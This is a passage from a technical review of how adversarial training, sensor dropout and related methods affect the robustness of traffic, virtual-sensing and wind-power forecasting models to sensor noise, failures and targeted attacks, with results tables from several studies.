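The version pretrained only on mean-filled readings was the most robust when a sensor was set to its mean. But on a track not in the training data, it handled constant offsets worse than a model without pretraining. The version pretrained on all three faults handled offsets much better. It also did well when readings were doubled, a fault it had not been trained on. Pretraining helped only slightly against noise. The pretrained models had 650 passes through the training data in total and the comparison model only 50, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

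The researchers also used the method in a self-driving Lexus to estimate the angle at which the car was sliding. When they simulated faults in one wheel-speed sensor, the car stayed stable with the pretrained model but crossed the virtual track limits with the model that wasn't pretrained. Offsets and noise caused most of the problems, while replacing the sensor's reading with its mean had little effect on either model. When the forward-speed sensor was faulty, the car became unstable even with the pretrained model. A likely reason is that the other wheels' sensors can make up for one faulty wheel-speed sensor, but no other sensor measures forward speed equally well.

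### Adversarial training against gap training

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, compared these approaches directly with PGD. The task was virtual sensing, or estimating a quantity that is hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. It isn't forecasting, but the models also take a window of past readings. They trained the same transformer in four ways on nine datasets. One of the training methods was sensor dropout, which sets a random selection of sensors, about half on average, to zero in every training example.

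The table gives root mean squared error, averaged over the datasets and scaled so that the ordinary model's error on clean data is 1. The missing-sensor test sets one sensor's whole window to its mean. The noise test adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.15 and 3 to one sensor's readings.

| Training | Clean | One sensor missing | One sensor noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.84 |
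| PGD adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| Pretraining on simulated faults | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.85 |
| Sensor dropout | 1.27 | 1.31 | 2.40 |

Adversarial training lowered the error with a missing sensor by only 2% on average. Degradation fell from 1.72 to 1.28, but nearly all of that reduction came from a higher clean error. The small gain in error with a missing sensor came from two datasets, on tyre temperature and fine-particle pollution, and that error rose on six of the others. The researchers chose PGD's budget and other settings partly for robustness to mean-filled sensors, so the comparison was not biased against PGD.

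Sensor dropout cut the model's error by 24% when a sensor was missing but raised it by 30% under noise. A method that protects against missing data therefore does not necessarily protect against noise. All three methods also made the model less accurate on clean data, so each has a drawback for a system whose sensors rarely fail.

### An attack that deletes readings

These results may reflect the choice of attack rather than a general weakness of adversarial training. PGD with a small budget never produces anything like a gap, so the model never trains on one. A larger budget would not solve this. Covering the case where the 8 a.m. reading is set to zero would require a budget of 1.5, which would also let the attacker change every other reading by that much. In the earlier linear example, a budget above about 1.13 already made the model ignore its inputs and always predict the average.

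Adversarial training matches missing data more closely when the attacker deletes a few whole readings. Globerson and Roweis found that training against worst-case deletions protected digit classifiers against random ones. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) applies the idea to energy forecasting. Its attack tries deleting each input in turn, keeps the deletion that raises the error most, and repeats until it reaches a set number of deletions or the error stops rising. The forecasting model then trains on data with these gaps.

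Training against deletion attacks can make a model ignore useful readings, though. In the evening rush-hour example, training against an attacker who may delete the 8 a.m. reading drives that reading's weight to zero. The added error when the reading is missing falls from 1.08 to 0.16, the lowest possible, but the model now makes the same error when the reading is present. A mask alone doesn't help, because the training objective counts only the worse of the two cases for each window. If the training data also includes undamaged windows, the model can reduce its training loss by using the reading whenever it is available.

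Adversarial training can't recover information that no sensor recorded, even when the attacks are well chosen. In the long gaps that Windmann and colleagues simulate, all sensors stop recording at once, so a model can rely only on data from the hours before and after the gap and on the patterns it learned in training.

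## How graph models spread or average out damaged readings

A graph forecaster can use neighbouring sensors' readings to make up for a failed sensor, but the same connections also carry bad readings into the forecasts for healthy sensors. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the size of the errors and whether nearby sensors share them.

### One step of message passing

Suppose a speed sensor at a freeway junction is connected to three neighbouring sensors, and all four read 60 mph. In one step of message passing, the model replaces the junction sensor's value with the mean of all four readings, which is also 60 mph.

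If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors partly cancel and the mean has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt4=\sigma/2$. If an attacker raises all four readings by $\varepsilon$, the mean rises by the full $\varepsilon$. If one detector fails and the system records 0 mph, the mean drops by 15 mph, to 45 mph.

The damage is much smaller if the zero is in standardised units, where it means the average. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) give a mean speed of 63.4 mph and a standard deviation of 8.25 mph for PEMS04, a dataset from 307 Californian freeway sensors. A standardised zero therefore stands for 63.4 mph and raises the four-sensor mean by only 0.9 mph. A raw reading of 0 mph would be −7.7 in standardised units, lower than any speed in the dataset.

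In a traffic jam, however, a standardised zero does more harm than a raw zero. The table shows how far one bad reading moves the mean when all four true speeds are the same.

| True speed | Value recorded for the failed sensor | Change in the mean | In standardised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 0 mph (raw zero) | −15 mph | −1.8 |
| 60 mph | 63.4 mph (standardised zero) | +0.9 mph | +0.1 |
| 20 mph | 0 mph (raw zero) | −5 mph | −0.6 |
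| 20 mph | 63.4 mph (standardised zero) | +10.9 mph | +1.3 |

An attack on all four sensors with a budget of 0.1 also moves their mean by 0.1. Adversarial training at that budget could therefore plausibly cover a standardised zero in free-flowing traffic, but not in a jam. It could not plausibly cover a raw zero in either case.

Adversarial training does not favour the four-sensor mean over the junction sensor's own reading, just as it does not favour linear forecasters that average past readings over those that repeat them. It does discourage models that rely on differences between sensors. For example, a forecast of twice the junction's speed minus its neighbours' mean might detect an approaching jam, but it moves by $3\varepsilon$ under attack and has noise of about $2.1\sigma$. Discouraging this forecast would help against noise, but the model might also lose its warning of the jam.

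Averaging has a cost of its own, because traffic differs from road to road. Suppose each neighbour's true speed differs from the junction's by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\tau$. As an estimate of the true speed at the junction, the sensor's own reading has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, and the four-sensor mean has

$$\frac{3\tau^2+4\sigma^2}{16}$$

The mean is better only if $\tau<2\sigma$. This typically requires the neighbours' speeds to be within 1.65 mph of the junction's when the noise is 0.1 in standardised units, and within 8.25 mph when it is 0.5. *Geometric Generative Modeling with Noise-Conditioned Graph Networks* (2025) similarly proves that a node gains most from a wide neighbourhood when noise is high and from a narrow one when noise is low. A model trained only on clean data may therefore average too little when the data is noisy.

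A second step of message passing carries the damage further. If every sensor has three neighbours and the roads form no short loops, a raw zero in place of 60 mph now lowers the value by 15 mph at the failed sensor, 7.5 mph at each of its neighbours, and 3.75 mph at each of the six sensors beyond them. The error is spread over ten sensors but still totals 60 mph. Independent noise falls to about $0.36\sigma$ at each sensor.

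Trained models use learned weights and nonlinear layers instead of plain averages. *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) measures influence in such models by how fast one sensor's internal representation changes with an earlier input at another sensor. In the averaging example, this rate is the weight, which is ¼ after one step.

### An attack on a single sensor

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, tested how far damage spreads in trained models. They forecast speeds 15 minutes ahead at 200 Californian detectors, using three graph forecasters: STGCN, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet. Their attack alters the readings of one sensor and works in three stages:

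1. Choose a false target for the forecast, since the true future is unknown. For a sensor that currently reads below the average speed, the target is the highest speed in the dataset. For any other sensor, it is the lowest.
2. Find the most influential sensor. The attack applies a fixed perturbation to one candidate at a time and counts the sensors whose forecasts are then wrong by more than 5 km/h. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates, avoids having to try every sensor.
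3. Compute a new perturbation for that sensor, changing each reading by up to 15 km/h to push the forecasts towards the false target.

The table shows the relative increase in mean percentage error across the whole network.

| Damage | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the most influential sensor, up to 15 km/h | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Same attack on the sensor with most neighbours | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
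| Random noise of the same scale on the most influential sensor | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Attack on every sensor, 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |

Altering one sensor by 15 km/h did about as much harm as altering every sensor by 2 km/h. The error rose by more than 30% at 17 to 22 of the 200 sensors. In a smaller network of 100 Los Angeles sensors, the attack raised the error by at least 5% at 42 to 51 of them, depending on the model, even with a limit of 5 km/h.

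Random noise on the same sensor did only about an eighth as much harm, and it did not raise any sensor's error by more than 30%. So adversarial training has little network-wide damage to prevent when noise affects only one sensor. Liu and colleagues did not train any model adversarially or test noise on every sensor at once, which is more common in robustness experiments.

The sensor with the most neighbours was a poor target. Liu and colleagues suggest that combining its readings with its neighbours' makes it more robust. This fits the averaging example, in which each added neighbour reduces the weight of a sensor's own reading.

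### Failed sensors and their healthy neighbours

Hamad and colleagues took four forecasters trained on complete data and tested them with all the readings from randomly chosen sensors set to raw zero. DCRNN and D2STGNN are graph models, Trafformer is a transformer, and Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model. The table gives their mean absolute error on PEMS04 in standardised units, averaged over traffic flow, speed and occupancy.

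| Model | No sensors failed | 10% failed | 30% failed | 50% failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.766 | 1.107 |
| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 2.177 | 3.078 |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.949 |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.680 | 0.951 |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model on complete data and the least accurate once 10% of sensors had failed. If it had forecast zero for the failed sensors and kept its usual accuracy elsewhere, its error would have been about 0.48. Its actual error was 0.666, so either its forecasts for the failed sensors were worse than zero, or the damage spread to working sensors. The averages cover both groups, so they don't show which happened. On PEMS08, a similar dataset with 170 sensors, the model's error rose only from 0.158 to 0.391.

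In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) let half the sensors fail, filled the gaps with each sensor's mean, and measured squared error only at the working half. Their main model, SOFTS, pools all the sensors into one shared summary and passes that back to each of them, without using a road map. They compared it with PatchTST, which forecasts each sensor from its own history, so one sensor's failure can't affect another's forecast.

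| | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFTS's advantage over PatchTST, all sensors working | 42.9% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| SOFTS's advantage, half the sensors failed | −7.4% | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| Degradation of SOFTS at healthy sensors | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| Advantage with latent completion, half failed | 42.0% | 63.6% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, SOFTS's error at sensors with intact readings nearly doubled, even when missing readings at other sensors were replaced with the mean. SOFTS became less accurate than PatchTST, which ignores other sensors. The increase in SOFTS's error can be calculated from the change in its advantage over PatchTST, because PatchTST's error stays constant.

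The last row shows how well readings from working sensors can replace those from failed ones. In the junction example, a model with a record of which sensor had failed could average the other three and recover 60 mph exactly. Latent completion does something similar with the network's internal representations. During training, it hides each sensor with a probability of 30% and learns to predict the missing representation from the remaining sensors. When forecasting, it fills in the representations of sensors that the monitoring system reports as failed. Without the list of failed sensors, the same trained model's error was 31% to 38% higher, so training with hidden sensors was not enough on its own.

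A simpler repair, using linear regression to reconstruct the missing readings from working sensors, also cut SOFTS's error, by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with mean filling.

Neighbours are least reliable as substitutes when something unusual happens. *CTRL-FM* (2026), a method for reconstructing long sensor outages, notes that neighbouring traffic sensors can be in different states of congestion and that the graph can mislead during incidents. If a crash slows traffic to 20 mph only at the junction, its three neighbours still average 60 mph.

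### Errors that neighbours share

A graph model can't use neighbouring sensors to correct an error that they all share. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) presents an attack that imitates real congestion on five connected sensors and their immediate neighbours. The attack isn't restricted to small perturbations, but it penalises sudden changes over time and disagreement between neighbouring sensors. In one example from the San Francisco Bay Area, lowering the readings from about 69 to 59 mph made Graph WaveNet forecast a jam at 31 mph, when the true speed was 68 mph. A group of sensors with the same calibration error could produce a similarly consistent false pattern, though it would not be optimised to mislead the model.

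Zhang then tested whether RDAT, a form of adversarial training for traffic models that uses small, bounded perturbations, protects against this attack. The test covered five graph forecasters on three datasets. Error at the targeted sensors fell in ten of the 15 combinations and rose in five. Most of the reductions were modest, and Zhang calls the defence "nearly useless", but the error of STTN, a transformer-based model, fell by 49% on one dataset and 63% on another. Training on the congestion-like attack itself reduced the error in all 15 cases. Training on small perturbations therefore did not reliably protect the models even against another attack, when its changes were large and shared between neighbouring sensors.

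Averaging error over a whole network can hide damage at a few sensors. Under a bounded attack on five of the Bay Area's 325 sensors, Graph WaveNet's error at those five rose from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If forecasts at the other sensors stayed the same, the network's average error would rise by only 0.06 mph.

### The TSFusion experiment

Lin and colleagues ran the graph experiment closest to the question of transfer, and its later journal version is *TSFusion* (2026). Their model, also called TSFusion, has two main parts. The local part alternates convolutions over time with message passing between nearby sensors, much as in the junction example but with more weight on closer neighbours. The global part is a transformer that lets any two sensors exchange information at any distance. A learned gate sets how much each part contributes. The transformer lets a bad reading reach distant sensors directly,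 but it also lets the model draw on distant sensors with similar traffic.

Lin and colleagues used working-day data from PeMSD4 and PeMSD8 (also called PEMS04 and PEMS08) and filled existing gaps by linear interpolation. They compared normally and adversarially trained versions of TSFusion under Gaussian noise at five levels from 0.1 to 0.5, and with 10%, 30% or 50% of the input features set to zero at random. Adversarial training helped slightly against noise, but they found no significant evidence that it helps with missing data. In a third test, TSFusion was more robust to adversarial attack than rival models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its architecture and do not state how much adversarial training contributed.

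They cite Mądry and colleagues for the training method but do not specify the attack, its budget or the number of steps, so it is unclear how strong the adversarial training was. A very small budget could explain the weak results just as well as a general failure to transfer.

The paper shows its robustness results only as plotted curves, without error bars or a statistical test, and no table gives the adversarially trained version's error on clean data. Readers can see which version did better but can't reliably calculate the degradation. The gain against noise could also be chance. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead on PeMSD4, the paper gives the ordinary TSFusion's mean absolute error as 8.59 in one table and 8.35 in another. It doesn't explain this difference of about 3%, so a gain of that size from adversarial training would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

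The noise levels are also hard to interpret, because the data include flow, speed and occupancy, which have very different scales, and may not have been fully standardised. Going by Hamad and colleagues' statistics for PEMS04, noise of 0.5 in raw units is 0.003 standard deviations for flow, 0.06 for speed and about 10 for occupancy, which the dataset records as a fraction. If all three were inputs in these units, the noise would barely change flow and speed but would swamp occupancy. Adversarial training might then have helped simply by making the model rely less on occupancy.

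The meaning of the zeros is similarly uncertain. Lin and colleagues inserted them and subtracted the mean during preprocessing, but they do not say which they did first. The order determines whether a zero stands for an empty road or average traffic. Among other studies, Hamad and colleagues use raw zeros, while *Uniform Inductive Spatio-Temporal Kriging* (2026) inserts zeros after standardising.

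With either order, the missing-data test may have been far harsher than the noise test. On PEMS04, replacing a flow reading with a raw zero changes it by 209 vehicles on average, and replacing it with the mean typically changes it by about 157. The strongest noise, if added in raw units, changes it by about half a vehicle. The two results could therefore differ because of the size of the damage as much as its kind. If the data were fully standardised, the two kinds of damage would be much closer in size and the contrast would be more informative.

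Inserting zeros during preprocessing could also have put gaps in the training data, and the paper does not rule this out. If so, both versions of the model were trained on data with missing readings, and the experiment did not test whether adversarial training alone prepares a model for them.

The gaps were probably scattered. If half the readings go missing independently, a sensor loses all 12 readings in its one-hour window only about once in 4,000 windows, and all four sensors in the junction example lack a reading at the same moment only one time in 16. TSFusion could nearly always use a recent or nearby reading, which would leave adversarial training little to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about outages that remove whole sensors, like those simulated by Hamad and colleagues and by Shabanpour and colleagues.

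Other graph forecasters might also respond differently to the same training. In Zhang's experiments on PeMSD4, RDAT cut STTN's error under the congestion-like attack by 63% but raised Graph WaveNet's by 26%. TSFusion's results are good evidence against a large benefit for that model on scattered gaps, but they can't show that adversarial training fails to protect graph forecasters in general.

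## Adversarial training aimed at a few sensors

A broken sensor usually produces large errors in its own readings and leaves its neighbours' readings intact, whereas ordinary PGD training changes every reading slightly. A single bad sensor can be enough to ruin a prediction. Brandt and colleagues damaged one sensor at a time in their virtual-sensing tests, and each of the six types of model did worse under at least one fault than a baseline that always predicts the average.

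Training on attacks that strongly alter the readings of a few sensors might therefore prepare a forecasting model better for real faults. Such training protects against similar attacks, often very well. But most studies that use it measure only error under attack, so there is little direct evidence on whether it helps with random noise or missing data.

### How the attack picks its sensors

The 2022 traffic attack by Liu and colleagues first runs a few steps of PGD and computes how strongly the forecast error responds to each sensor's readings, averaged over a batch of windows. It targets the 10% of sensors whose readings affect the error most. The attack then returns to the original readings and runs PGD on the targets alone, which only requires multiplying each PGD step by 1 for a target and by 0 for any other sensor. The targets can change with the traffic, since a sensor that matters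 in the morning rush may not matter at night.

Targeting the top-ranked sensors instead of random ones does much more damage to some models than to others. On PEMS-BAY, a dataset of speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, an attack on randomly chosen sensors raised the mean absolute error of MTGNN, a graph forecaster, from 2.2 to 5.5 mph, while an attack on the top-ranked sensors raised it to 15.0 mph. Graph WaveNet's error was 5.0 mph under the random attack and 6.1 mph under the ranked one. Real sensors don't fail in order of importance, so for a model like MTGNN the ranked attack is far harsher than a typical set of failures.

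Liu and colleagues scaled the data to run from 0 to 1 and set the budget to 0.5, half the data's range. They describe the changes as imperceptible to humans, which is hard to believe at that size. But the large budget is an advantage for ordinary faults, because the model trains on changes as large as those that many real faults cause. If speeds run from 0 to 80 mph, for example, each targeted reading can move by up to 40 mph. The table shows which faults would fall within these limits, using the same PEMS04 speed statistics as before.

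| Damage | Change to a reading | Within the training limits? |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails at 60 mph and records 0 | 60 mph | No, the change is too large |
| One sensor fails at 60 mph, filled with the mean | 3.4 mph | Yes |
| One sensor fails at 30 mph, filled with the mean | 33.4 mph | Yes |
| One sensor fails at 20 mph, filled with the mean | 43.4 mph | No, the change is slightly too large |
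| Noise with σ = 0.5 on one sensor in ten | rarely over 12 mph | Yes |
| The same noise on every sensor | rarely over 12 mph | No, too many sensors |
| Half the sensors fail | varies | No, too many sensors |

A budget this large also encourages the model to learn from neighbouring sensors. A small budget leaves a rush-hour peak visible, but with a budget of 40 mph, a reading of 40 mph could correspond to any true speed in the dataset.

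Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attack can move the forecasts:

$$\|f(X)-f(X')\|_2^2 \;\le\; (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of attacked sensors, $C$ the largest number of neighbours any sensor has, $L$ the number of layers, $\lambda$ a cap on the size of each layer's weights, and $\beta$ the steepness of its activation function. By this formula, altering 32 sensors by 0.5 is equivalent to altering all 325 by 0.16. The proof also works for unintentional damage if the total squared change replaces $\varepsilon^2\eta$. For noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on every sensor, that total is only about a tenth as large as for the attack.

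However, the limit is too loose to be very useful. With four neighbours, two layers and the other two factors equal to 1, it allows the attack on 32 sensors to move a typical forecast by 2.5 times the range of the data. It also doesn't show whether adversarial training helps, except that smaller weights would lower the limit.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues used the attack to train Graph WaveNet. Under attack on randomly chosen sensors, the ordinary model's error was 6.15 mph. Training against randomly chosen sensors cut this to 2.54 mph, and training against ranked sensors cut it to 2.47 mph. Error on clean data rose slightly, from 2.03 mph to 2.12 and 2.09 mph respectively. Both versions altered only some of the sensors, so the comparison doesn't show whether that works better than altering all of them. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty on squared weights, but it didn't protect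 the model, so adversarial training must have done more here than shrink the weights as ridge regression does.

### Changing the sensors during training

If training always attacks the same sensors, the model may learn to rely less on them and stay vulnerable to attacks on the others. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, found that training against a fixed set, such as the best-connected sensors, protected the model less than attacking a new random set at each step. Their method, RDAT, also keeps changing the set, but it learns which sensors to choose instead of picking them at random.

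A second network, the selector, chooses the sensors one at a time. Its reward is the forecast error its choice causes minus the error caused by the sensors that the 2022 ranking would have chosen. Without the subtraction, the rewards would shrink as the forecaster became more robust, wrongly signaling that the selector's choices were getting worse. To save computation, Liu and colleagues score each choice by adding uniform random noise to the chosen sensors. The selector therefore learns which sensors increase forecast error most when they are noisy, while the forecaster trains on PGD perturbations of those sensors.

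Constantly changing the targets creates another problem, because the forecaster can forget how to handle the sensors it met earlier. RDAT counters this with self-distillation, in which an earlier version of the model teaches the current one. Write $x$ for the clean window, $x'$ for the attacked one and $f_{\text{prev}}$ for the model as it stood one pass through the training data earlier. The training loss is

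$$L\big(f(x'),\,y\big) + 0.4\,L\big(f(x'),\,f_{\text{prev}}(x)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to forecast the true future from attacked readings, and the second trains it to match the earlier model's forecasts from clean readings. Merlin's teacher and student models work in a similar way for missing data.

The table gives mean absolute error in mph for PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. The attack altered a random 20% of the sensors, twice the share attacked in training. All figures are averages over five runs.

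| Model and data | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Random sensors: clean | Random sensors: attacked | RDAT: clean | RDAT: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.78 | 6.42 | 1.89 | 2.19 | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 22.4 | 84.8 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.9 | 88.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 41.5 |
| ASTGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.3 | 111.9 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

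Both kinds of adversarial training removed most of the damage. RDAT is more complex than random selection but performed little better, and for STGCN it did slightly worse. The differences on PeMS-D4 are also small compared with the variation between runs.

How much RDAT increases error on clean data depends on the model. The increase is about 1% for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, but 23% for STGCN and 28% for ASTGCN. Judged by average error alone, RDAT would be worth using on STGCN only if the sensors were under this kind of attack more than about 12% of the time. Ordinary faults usually do less damage than an attack, so they would have to be even more frequent to justify using it.

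Liu and colleagues also found that attacking 10% of the sensors during training gave a more robust model than attacking a larger share. They attribute this to overfitting, since training was unstable when they attacked 80%. The experiment compared large changes to a few sensors with large changes to many, so it doesn't directly support concentrating on a few sensors. Altering 80% of the sensors by up to half the data's range leaves little information to forecast from, and a model trained that way may learn to ignore its inputs. Comparing large changes to a few sensors with slight changes to every sensor would be a better test.

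Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY was only 12% higher under attack than on clean data, even though a fifth of the sensors were badly wrong. The model may have learned to check each sensor against its neighbours, which should also help when a sensor fails. Or it may have learned to recognise the attack. PGD took five steps of 0.1, so if it started from the true readings, it would normally change each one by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, up or down. Consecutive readings could then jump in ways that real traffic never does. A model that relied on detecting such jumps might cope with noise, which also causes them, but not with a sensor frozen at a plausible speed.

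Tests with noise and failed sensors could distinguish these explanations, but the RDAT experiments include neither. In the TSFusion experiment, Lin and colleagues did test noise and missing data, but they did not specify the attack used in training.

### When the attack is the fault itself

The closest match between attack and fault comes from a study of wind power forecasting. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* trains models against an attack that deletes the most important inputs, then tests them on simulated outages at eight wind plants in New York State. The models receive the last three 15-minute readings from each plant, any of which may be missing, and a weather-based forecast that is always available.

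Training against deletions can make a model put too little weight on useful readings. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* avoids this by adjusting the weights according to which readings are missing. Forecaster B from the linear examples averages four readings with weights of ¼. If one is missing, adding 1/12 to each remaining weight raises it to ⅓, so the forecast is again an average. The method learns a correction like this for each input and adds the corrections together when several inputs are missing. The result is only approximate, since with two of B's readings missing, the remaining weights become 5/12 instead of ½.

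The method can also divide the possible combinations of missing inputs into groups and learn separate weights for each group. It finds the input whose absence hurts the forecast most, makes one group for when that input is present and another for when it is missing, and repeats until it has ten groups. When every reading is available, the system uses weights from ordinary training, so the protection doesn't reduce accuracy on complete data. The evening rush-hour forecaster couldn't do this because it had to use one weight for both cases.

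When each gap lasted a single step, filling it with the last recorded value worked best, and the adversarially trained models did almost as well. When gaps lasted 75 minutes or two and a half hours on average, the adversarially trained models with ten learned groups did best. This held for both linear models and small neural networks.

One comparison method was trained on randomly chosen deletions, with separate weights for each number of missing inputs. For linear models, the best version with learned groups beat its counterpart with random deletions by 39% when forecasting 15 minutes ahead and by 7% at four hours. However, the two differ both in how they group the gaps and in how they choose the deletions, so the worst-case search may not explain the whole improvement.

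These are good results for adversarial training against missing data, but they don't show transfer, because the models were trained and tested on the same kind of damage. The test did not include noise. The method also requires knowing which readings are missing, so it would not help with a sensor that keeps reporting wrong values.

### SAFER-Predictor

*SAFER-predictor* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training directly to missing and noisy traffic data. Its method, called sparse adversarial training, first pre-trains the model on undisturbed data to learn normal traffic patterns, then fine-tunes it on worst-case inputs with the usual min-max procedure. This order may help because attacks on a pre-trained model exploit the weaknesses that remain after ordinary training, rather than ones that ordinary training might have removed anyway.

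Liu and colleagues report that the method makes representative traffic models more stable and keeps accuracy high under various perturbations. They also derive an upper bound on the trained model's forecast error at certain noise levels.

The abstract reports this as one overall result, without separate gains for noise and missing data, so it does not show that the method helps with both. In tests by Brandt and colleagues, sensor dropout had opposite effects under noise and under missing data, which a single average would have hidden.

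The choice of baseline matters just as much. To attribute an improvement to the min-max step, researchers would have to compare it with fine-tuning the same pre-trained model for equally long on random noise, and separately on random gaps. If the only baseline is ordinary training, the improvement could come from the extra training or from exposure to any kind of damaged window. The error bound can't replace this comparison, because a limit on the error under noise doesn't show that the ordinary model's error would be higher. A bound for noise also doesn't automatically cover gaps.

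### RDAT against false congestion

Zhang's 2026 test of RDAT on false congestion is the best evidence on whether training against strong changes to a few sensors also protects against strong changes of a different shape. The table shows how each kind of training changed the error at the five targeted sensors, compared with the undefended model under the same attack. In each cell, the first figure is for RDAT and the second is for training on the false-congestion attack itself.

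| Model | PEMS-BAY | METR-LA | PeMS-D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | −3% / −65% | −7% / −4% | +26% / −41% |
| STGCN | −4% / −71% | +11% / −11% | +2% / −59% |
| DCRNN | −14% / −70% | −20% / −37% | −27% / −74% |
| STTN | −49% / −82% | +5% / −29% | −63% / −53% |
| STAGGCN | −6% / −55% | −7% / −44% | +6% / −76% |

Zhang concludes that robustness from adversarial training is "attack-specific", which is a fair description of the typical case. RDAT reduced error by a median of 6%, compared with 55% for training on the attack itself.

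It is too strong as a general rule, though. RDAT reduced DCRNN's error by 14% to 27% on all three datasets, and on PeMS-D4 it protected STTN better than training on the attack itself did. Zhang doesn't explain these exceptions. The architecture can't be the whole reason, because STTN's error rose slightly on METR-LA. Zhang reports repeated runs for only three of the 15 settings, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

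False congestion is also an especially hard test for a model that has learned to check a sensor against its neighbours, because the attack alters the neighbours' readings too. A single dead sensor among working ones is much easier to handle. RDAT could fail Zhang's test and still help with isolated faults, although it would probably do little against an outage that disables every sensor along a stretch of road.

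Even a model trained on the right kind of damage can have much larger errors when the damage spreads further than it did in training. On PEMS-BAY, STGCN trained on false congestion had an error of 13.7 mph when the attack reached only the immediate neighbours, as in training. The error rose to 25.6 mph when the attack reached sensors two steps away, and to 34.8 mph at three steps. If outages behave similarly, a model trained on failures of single sensors may be poorly prepared for the loss of a whole district. Training on gaps of many sizes, as in Merlin, would be safer.

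### Flagging suspect sensors

Zhang's alternative, VetTraffic, adds a detector that compares each sensor's readings with those upstream and downstream and checks for unnatural changes over time. It then gives each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A small adapter network uses these scores and estimates from neighbouring sensors to adjust the forecaster's input.

The forecaster is the version already trained on false congestion, and its weights stay fixed while the detector and adapter are trained. The adapter initially makes no adjustment, so the combined system starts with the same accuracy as the forecaster alone.

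VetTraffic lowered the error further in 13 of the 15 settings, with a median reduction of 12%. It tied in one and did slightly worse in the other, both on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three road networks. In the Bay Area example, the true speed was 68 mph. The undefended model forecast a jam at 31 mph, the model trained on the attack forecast 54 mph, and VetTraffic forecast 60 mph.

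Such a detector could plausibly also help with ordinary faults, because a sensor stuck at zero between two others reading 60 mph is an obvious misfit, and random noise makes readings jump unnaturally from one step to the next. However, Zhang did not test noise or missing data, and the detector learned from examples of false congestion, so it might not recognise a different fault. It would also struggle if neighbouring sensors all failed in the same way. A mask flags readings already known to be missing, without guesswork.

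False alarms are the main risk. In the slowest quarter of the clean data, the detector flagged no sensors, compared with 62% to 100% under attack. This is reassuring about everyday congestion, which accounts for most slow traffic. But a crash that stops one road while its neighbours flow freely looks much more like a faulty sensor, and a forecaster that discounted the readings from that road would fail when the forecast mattered most. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could wrongly flag a genuine event that resembles an attack.

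### Data that are mostly zeros

Choosing sensors by their gradients can also shift a model's training away from rare events. Bai, Ji and colleagues, in *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025), studied forecasts of traffic accidents in New York and Chicago, where most places have no accidents most of the time. The table shows recall, the percentage of the rare non-zero cases that the model correctly identified. The attack ranks its targets by gradient.

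| Training | New York: clean | New York: attacked | Chicago: clean | Chicago: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.0 | 27.4 | 19.3 | 16.2 |
| Adversarial, random targets | 32.3 | 30.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial, best-connected targets | 32.1 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Adversarial, targets ranked by gradient | 31.9 | 31.0 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| MinGRE | 34.0 | 34.0 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

Adversarial training made the models miss more accidents on clean data and fewer under attack. Ranking the targets by gradient strengthened both effects, although the differences between the three selection methods were small. Recall for the zeros fell by at most 0.6 points on clean data.

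Bai and colleagues attribute the loss partly to ranking places by gradient size when choosing which to attack. Places with accidents tend to have smaller gradients than places without, so they are rarely chosen, and the model trains mostly on attacked places that had no accidents. Adversarial training also made the model's internal representations of the two groups harder to tell apart. Their method, MinGRE, reweights the gradients so that places with accidents are attacked more often. It also adds a training term that pushes the two groups' representations apart, especially where the model is uncertain.

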